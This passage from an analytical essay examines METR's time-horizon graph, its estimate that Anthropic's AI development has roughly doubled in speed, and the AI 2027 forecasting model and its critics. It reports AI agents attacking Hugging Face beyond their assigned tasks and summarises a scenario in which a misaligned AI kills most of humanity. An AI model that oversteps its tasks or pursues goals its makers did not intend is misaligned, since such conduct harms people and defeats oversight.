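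Congress asked for another review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee proposed four scenarios for future modellers, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but ran no models of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. It warned that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the effects on society. It found that researchers know much less about fuel in cities than in forests, and that old urban fires may be poor guides to modern ones. The National Academies also called for systematic comparisons of the models. These would show how much the climate models' results differ for the same amount of soot, but determining how much soot there would be requires better data on fires. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reported that scientists were still divided after the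 study came out.

Better science may not be enough to change military planning. Johns Hopkins APL (2023), a laboratory that does research for the Pentagon, gave two reasons why American nuclear strategy ignores nuclear winter. One country can do little alone to reduce the danger, and the side that seems more worried about it may be at a disadvantage in a crisis. Neither reason depends on how cold a nuclear winter would be. The laboratory still recommended revisiting the strategy, since deterrence might fail.

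In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, including those on the climate, and to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

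## METR's time-horizon graph and its estimate of Anthropic's speed

Unlike models of nuclear winter, forecasts about AI can be checked against real results, because companies release new systems every few months and anyone with a good test can measure how each one performs. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, makes the best-known graph of such results, which plots the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In November 2026 METR also estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can check the graph in some detail, but most of the evidence for the estimate is secret.

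### How METR draws the graph

Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Each benchmark soon becomes too easy for new systems, and a score on one is of little use in predicting a score on the next. The commentary *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that this left forecasters with nothing to extrapolate, since nobody had yet built the benchmarks that would challenge later systems.

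*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, by how long they take a skilled person. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity were timed on many of the tasks. Where several people succeeded, METR used the geometric mean of their times, and where it had no successful attempt, a researcher estimated the time. AI systems then tried the same tasks, usually about eight times each, and each attempt either passed or failed.

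METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of task length, to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

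Suppose a system has a horizon h of four hours and a β of 1. It would complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time and sixteen-hour tasks 20% of the time. With the same horizon but a β of 0.5, it would reach 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

METR then plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Over the six years of systems covered in the 2025 paper, horizons doubled roughly every seven months. The earliest system, GPT-2, had a horizon of about a second, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about an hour.

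In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to about 230 tasks and re-estimated the models' time horizons. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, but for systems released since 2024 the revision shortened it from 109 days to 89. METR pointed out that the old and new suites shared many tasks, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

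By then the best systems were completing most of the long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and harder tasks for their November update. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### How much depends on the slope

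The table starts from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 and applies each of METR's doubling times. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, takes about 7.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 167 hours | Horizon it implies for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2025 paper | 52 months (mid-2029) | 7 hours |
| 196 days | January 2026 revision, all systems | 48 months (early 2029) | 9 hours |
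| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 27 months (mid-2027) | 47 hours |
| 89 days | January 2026 revision, systems since 2024 | 22 months (start of 2027) | 115 hours |

The measured figure of 27 hours lies between the slow pair and the fast pair. The seven-month trend was a real forecast, and it failed validation because the systems released since then improved faster than it predicted. METR had mentioned that progress since 2024 might be faster, but had only six data points for this. The 89-day trend overestimated progress by a larger margin, though the comparison is rough because the November tasks differ from the earlier ones.

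An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon in March 2025 was half an hour instead of an hour, every date in the table comes three to seven months later (one doubling).

Forecasters have also struggled to predict this slope. Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her median forecast in January for the end of the year was 24 hours. A month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who was working at METR by March, decided that her forecast had been much too low. The forecast now looks about right, at least on the new tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, plots three trends, and the November figure is evidence against the one in which growth slows back to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

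### Who relies on it

In February 2026 Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the tech world as closely following the graph's latest update, and told listeners that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months. METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled in that time, but a system that can do a two-hour task is not obviously twice as good as one that can do a one-hour task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a *MIT Technology Review* article, gave the original plot's doubling time as four months instead of seven. By the table above, an error of that size moves the arrival of month-long tasks by nearly two years.

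Forecasters rely on the graph more heavily. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, as calling the graph the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Governments have formally committed to METR more than to its graph. METR belongs to an AI safety consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. It also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, but his subject was cases in which AI agents had misbehaved (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In an explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip observes that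 METR's struggle to keep its tasks hard enough echoes a concern in the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments. This doesn't show that officials rely on the graph. Lawmakers who want a threshold for advanced AI have mostly defined it by compute, the processing used to train a system, rather than by hours of human work.

### What the horizon does not measure

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, listed the graph's limits in a January 2026 note for METR because he thought many people overstated its precision. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is eleven times the lower, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the November rate. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

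He also corrected how people read the number. A four-hour horizon means that half the time the system can replace four hours of human labour on this kind of task. The system usually finishes much faster than a person, so the figure is not how long it works alone. Nor can a manager hand over every task shorter than four hours, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot estimate horizons at 99%, which Kwa thought would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.

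The same method gave similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to look at a screen and click. Every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. So Kwa thinks nobody can yet say what a three-year horizon would mean in practice.

This roughly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, with the maker more doubtful than the users. Kwa still defended the slope. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so errors of two or three times in individual lengths hardly change the long-run trend. He was less sure about the recent acceleration, because a colleague had noticed that the human times for most of the long tasks were estimated rather than measured.

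Outside critics have also questioned the tasks. *Against the METR graph* doubts that they are realistic and notes that 97 of the original 170 came from a single set, HCAST. *How to game the METR plot* makes the sharpest objection, that a company could raise its score by writing training data for hacking puzzles and machine-learning engineering, or by paying a contractor to do it. Most tasks between a minute and 16 hours come from HCAST, whose makers published a description of each one. In the range that mattered most for the leading systems at the time, the graph rested on just 14 tasks, mostly of those two kinds. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had openly said that it was targeting those skills anyway.

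METR tested part of this in March 2026, when it examined how much its results depended on its own choices. About 15% of its tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most systems' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because of a few tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. This evidence addresses the charge that companies memorise the tasks better than it addresses the critic's real point, because a company can train a system on hacking puzzles in general without seeing METR's.

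The same analysis disclosed a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, where an unnecessary term had flattened every curve. Removing it cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. The fit can also produce odd results. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then drop more steeply. Nearly all these alternative estimates fell within the published intervals, which is better evidence that the intervals reflected the real uncertainty than that any single estimate was accurate.

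Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Whether ability is growing exponentially therefore depends on what one chooses to plot. This is right, and it means headlines like Coast FM's are unjustified. The objection matters less for the narrower question of when systems will complete month-long software tasks, because that question needs only a definition of the tasks.

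The November update partly addressed the critics' objections by including work that a computer cannot grade automatically. Companies train their systems heavily on problems with checkable answers, so a suite made only of such problems is likely to overstate the systems' ability. METR asked systems to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But the best recent designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI also reported that its systems did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The graph is strong evidence about software work that someone can specify and check, but it provides little evidence about how well systems decide what work to do.

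### Twice as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up its own development at the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's evidence as about fifteen interviews, benchmark scores, and data on compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

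The public part of the argument uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A ratio like this depends on the earlier rate as well as the later one. In an invented example, a company's index rises 10 points a year and then 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the first period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13.5 points, the ratio is only 1.4. METR's actual ratio was 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and *Twice as Fast,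 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the team was not unanimous. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

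Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and other work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

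Outsiders can compare public models' benchmark scores, but those give a weaker result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that agrees with METR, concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump in spring 2026 with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear only with the unreleased models included, and nobody outside Anthropic can run those models or check the 80% figure. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

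### Developers who felt faster

METR has other evidence on uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's speed or output, and some of it is better controlled. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The result applies to the tools of that time and to people who knew their own code very well, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

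METR ran another trial in late 2025. It reported in February 2026 that developers had held back the tasks they most wanted AI for, because they could not bear to do them by hand. One said, "my head's going to explode". This left the trial with too many of the tasks where AI helps least. A 2026 METR survey avoided this problem by not using random assignment. The median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

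Anthropic's staff reported a far larger speedup, saying in informal polls on the company's chat system that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Kwa estimated uplift from code output rather than from self-reports. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula multiplies their output by 8^0.5, or 2.8. Adjusting for the longer code that AI tends to write lowers this to about 2, and Kwa settled on 2.5. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

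A lab's progress also depends on compute, so doubling researchers' output does not double the pace. Kwa uses a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55.

| Evidence | Gain for researchers | Implied gain in the lab's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's simplest formula | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's staff polls | 12 | 3.9 |

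If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, METR's figures imply about 1.8 for AI alone. The estimate is therefore compatible with Kwa's calculation but hard to reconcile with the polls. The agreement with Kwa supports the estimate only mildly, because Kwa's data came from the spring and METR's from October, both sets came from Anthropic, and the exponent of 0.55 is a guess.

### How much trust carried over

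Many readers quickly accepted the November estimate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and a summary line at ABC News omitted the "around". In *Updates from METR report*, the AI strategy researcher Tom Davidson (2026) explains that he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. Other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, also revised their dates.

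The graph's reputation probably helped, though it is hard to separate from METR's own. In the first half of 2026 METR had publicly corrected its own fitting error and had told Anthropic that a risk report lacked adequate evidence. The people who ran the Anthropic study had not expected a large acceleration. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work. These are good reasons to believe that METR reported its views honestly.

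METR's reputation is a weaker reason to believe its estimate of Anthropic's speed than to believe its time-horizon graph. METR earned that reputation with a method that let outsiders read the task descriptions, refit the curves and argue about 14 tasks in one range. The Anthropic estimate depends on METR's reading of evidence that even the people who saw it found ambiguous, and METR has much less of a track record with that kind of judgement. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

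Some readers were easily persuaded because Anthropic was already reporting something similar. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from a figure in that version. The company and its evaluator therefore disagreed mostly about wording, but they drew on the same data, so their agreement adds little evidence.

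Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Keepin could critique the IIASA energy scenarios because the modellers had published their inputs. A congressional committee with the unredacted report, and staff able to understand it, could attempt the same with METR's estimate.

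## AI 2027 and the forecasting model behind it

The AI Futures Project was among the groups that changed their forecasts because of METR's November estimate. It is a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a website it published in April 2025. Most visitors read the story, a month-by-month account of AI becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The site also has numerical forecasts, with supporting research appendices and code.

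### A story that already had its date

In the story, AI takes over coding at a fictional company, OpenBrain, in early 2027, and China steals the company's best model. The AI then improves itself, and about a year after automating coding it outperforms the best humans at every mental task. By then its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down for a few months and humanity survives, partly through luck.

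Eli Lifland, who wrote much of the story and most of the timelines forecast, explained how the two fit together in an August 2026 podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team began writing in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do nearly all human work was 2027. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was later, but the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland finished the timelines forecast near the end, and moving the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecasts influenced the spacing of events, but he described them mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning.

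The forecasting model did not produce the date in AI 2027's title, but readers could easily think it had, because the site placed the story beside graphs, code and long appendices. The story's detail probably also made it more convincing, though Lifland put the chance that an AI would have the particular goals the story describes at perhaps 10% or 20%.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

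The timelines model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could match its best programmers, work 30 times as fast and run in many copies. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon graph, defining a system's horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes in early 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Lifland set the horizon for a superhuman coder at ten years of human work, and a fellow forecaster set it at a month and a half.

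The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and about as much to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. The total can never exceed a fixed limit:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

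Reaching the *n*th doubling takes 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As *n* grows, this total approaches 45 months, which is ten times the first doubling time, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
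| 1 trillion years of work | 53 | 20 years | 44.8 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The forecasters' thresholds differed by a factor of 80, but on the superexponential curve this makes a difference of less than eight months. The starting point also matters surprisingly little. A system that starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need 36 more doublings than one that starts at 15 minutes, but it would still reach 250 hours in under 45 months, only about 15 months later.

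The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which shortened all these times. As a result, even the curve that the forecasters called exponential grew faster than exponentially.

### The physicist's objections

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He had planned to ignore the work and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading. He could examine it closely because the team had published the model's code.

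His main objection was to the superexponential curve, for which he found hardly any evidence. One argument for it was that going from week-long to year-long tasks requires fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. He doubted this, especially for AI systems, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks. Another was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. He showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counted against the curve.

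A Reddit user tested the full simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. A defender can fairly reply that the curve was only meant to describe growth from about 15 minutes onwards, when AI starts to be useful to researchers. But then the forecasters need a reason to think the doubling times began to shorten at about the time they wrote the model.

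The simulation varied most of its inputs at random to represent uncertainty, but every run started from a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With a 5% reduction instead, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, in late 2032, and with 15% it would do so after 30 months, in late 2027.

titotal also ran the speed-up from AI backwards. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of its two forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. He then drew six curves, each of which somebody could defend as fitting METR's eleven data points with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of them. He endorsed none of them.

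| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast trend of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth quickens gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
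| Progress stops at about 10 hours | Never | Never |

Later measurements have ruled out some of these curves. By November 2026 public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is always shorter, so the first two curves were too fast. METR's long-run trend was too slow, and METR has seen no sign of a plateau. The two middle curves remain plausible, but they still differ by two years at either threshold. titotal's general point, that the early data was not enough to distinguish between very different futures, holds up well.

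### What Lifland accepted and what he defended

Lifland had checked the article for factual errors before it appeared, and he replied the same day. He and Kokotajlo awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most embarrassing was a graph on the website that supposedly showed the forecast but had not come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction instead of 10%, and its last data point was twice the correct value. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten the story to make it more engaging, had already shared versions of the graph as new results came in. Lifland compared it with real runs of the model and agreed that it was not representative.

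Lifland also dropped the argument about quicker releases, and agreed that the write-up should have explained that even the "exponential" case sped up. The model's second method supposedly relied on a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, but titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland conceded that these dates did not fit well with the rest of the model and that the write-up had not made clear how much the forecasters had adjusted them by judgement. He still defended adjusting a fitted curve when the forecaster knows something that is not in the data.

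Lifland disagreed that a model should leave out a process merely because nobody has measured it. Automation of research might matter more than anything else in the forecast, and leaving it out means assuming that it has no effect. He also defended publishing what he called the least bad model available, because publication showed where the team's beliefs came from, so that others could criticise them and build something better. He added that even without the superexponential curve, his model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

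This is a good defence of publishing the model but a weaker one of how the team presented it. The least bad model available may still be too poor to rely on, and readers who saw a polished graph could not tell how many of its inputs were guesses. Lifland admitted that the write-up did not prominently warn them. He had hesitated to add a warning because he feared people would dismiss the forecast as useless. Sagan had made a similar choice when he left the effect of winds out of his nuclear winter figures as a margin of safety.

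At first Lifland thought the critique would not move his median date much, but he later edited his reply to say that it might. He had already made a new version of the model, in which the 10% was uncertain. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, and it still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced the old model with one that has three stages, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, a milestone the team calls the automated coder. In the second, AI also acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it can replace every human researcher and becomes what the team calls a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself, and progress either speeds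 up towards superintelligence or fizzles out until the company gets more computing power.

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's superexponential case. Roughly two of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns, assuming that if AI doubled the output of research, progress would stay twice as fast forever, however hard new ideas became to find. A bug also exaggerated the speed-up from AI systems between today's and the superhuman coder. The rest came in about equal parts from new estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

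The team said that only some of the inputs rested on data and that the rest were intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo tested one of the most important choices, the shape of the curve. His version of the model put the automated coder in 2029 with a superexponential curve and in 2034 with an exponential curve and the same other inputs. An exponential curve with METR's faster recent doubling time gave 2030. After adjusting the model's output by judgement, Lifland put the median date for the automated coder at mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. An official who saw only the median would not see how uncertain he was.

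Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also checked the story against events. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they raised to 75% in July. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against the story's prediction of 85%, and AI had sped up software research by much less than predicted. METR's 80% horizon almost exactly matched a typical run of the original model that reached the story's date, but it had grown at only two-thirds of the pace on the faulty graph. Confusion over which of these was "AI 2027's prediction" could therefore have led to opposite verdicts on the same measurement.

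Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that professional forecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

The group then moved its dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and he now required a time horizon of one year instead of three. In August the group added methods that did not rely on the time horizon. It conceded that the old method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew which horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one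 would (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's favourite new method extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers.

### From the podcasts to the Senate

*AI 2027* reached a large audience within weeks. titotal quotes the team's own count of almost a million website visitors, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The team later wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the format, a scenario with interactive charts, had worked far better than they expected. Douthat's (2025) *New York Times* interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The headline left out all the uncertainty, including the fact that 2027 was not Kokotajlo's median.

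Six days later Ross Douthat, the same interviewer, published a conversation with Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. *AI #117*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, called this a reason to write essays and praised Vance's thinking about AI. But having read the forecast does not mean Vance relied on it. The conversation also covered immigration, trade and the new pope, according to Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Catholic News Agency (2025) reported Vance's view that the Church, but not the American government, was equipped to give full moral leadership on the changes AI would bring. That view does not depend on the year 2027 or on any particular forecast.

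Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, at the same hearing as METR's Chris Painter. His five-minute talk, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), did not mention the story or the model. His own guess was that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Most of his argument relied on a recent incident in which about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they knew this was outside their assigned tasks.

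The story had probably done a lot to make Kokotajlo known by the time he testified, and the senators could listen to him as an expert without judging the story or the simulation. Models often gain influence this way, which makes the influence hard to trace and hard to withdraw. The NRC could tell its staff to stop using Rasmussen's estimate of overall risk, but nobody can tell people to stop relying on an expert's general reputation.

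### Back to 2027

Less than six weeks after the hearing, Kokotajlo's estimate was out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

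The team's own model had not predicted this. In August, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The team tried to find out what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, it used several other methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
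| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up from AI per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first row keeps fewer than one in 25 of the runs in Kokotajlo's version, so it depends heavily on the unusual combinations of guesses that produced them. It also treats 1.7 as certain. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the speed-up had grown less abruptly in the remaining runs. The other rows share much of their evidence, and two rely on staff estimates of their own speed, which METR had found unreliable. Their agreement on 2027 and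 2028 is therefore weaker support than five separate methods would normally give.

Other forecasters who accepted METR's findings drew similar conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she called this the naive extrapolation. Davidson thought the evidence strongly supported earlier automation of research but only moderately supported the idea that progress would then keep accelerating by itself.

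Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. He argued that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual level, this alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast. He also found the staff's reported speed-ups implausible. He calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep using the best AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli took this to imply that AI made each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast.

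His argument about experiments is stronger, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. The survey covered OpenAI, and Anthropic may be ahead. He also pointed out that a finding about research at one company is weak evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly master all other white-collar work, which may need data that nobody has collected. This objection applies much more to the team's 35% to 65% estimate than to its date for automating research.

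Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon projected in *AI 2027* was more than 100 times longer than the one those companies measured on their employees' real tasks. The *AI 2027* forecast was for METR's benchmark, where it had done fairly well, so Naam's comparison mainly casts doubt on the benchmark as a measure of research. Lifland had chosen a ten-year threshold partly to allow for the difference between the benchmark and research, but on his superexponential curve this generous allowance added less than eight months to the forecast.

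### Two separate scores

If METR was right about Anthropic, the November revision supports the story's most contested claim, that AI would greatly speed up AI research within two years. In February the team had graded this as one of its worst predictions. The revision supports the rest of the story less, because a speed-up is not evidence that AI will pursue goals of its own or that a committee will vote to keep racing, and the deadline for superintelligence has not yet come.

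The same news is evidence against the August model, which gave the speed-up only a 4% chance. How strong that evidence is depends on how much one trusts METR's figure. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model and 20% confident in a rival view that put the chance at 40%. If the speed-up certainly happened, confidence in the model should fall to 29%. But if METR had a 90% chance of reporting such a figure when it was true and a 30% chance when it was false, confidence should fall only to 71%. The second calculation is probably more accurate, because METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3.

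The original model, which had a bug and left out diminishing returns, predicted that AI would speed up research much sooner. Correcting those errors in 2025 moved the team's forecast away from what METR reported a year later, but the corrections were still right. Oreskes and colleagues had warned that a model can succeed because two errors cancel each other, and the old model's errors may have offset another mistake. If so, its success would be no reason to trust its next forecast.

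In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revision but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He complained that many forecasters were making up for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

### Acting on a flawed model

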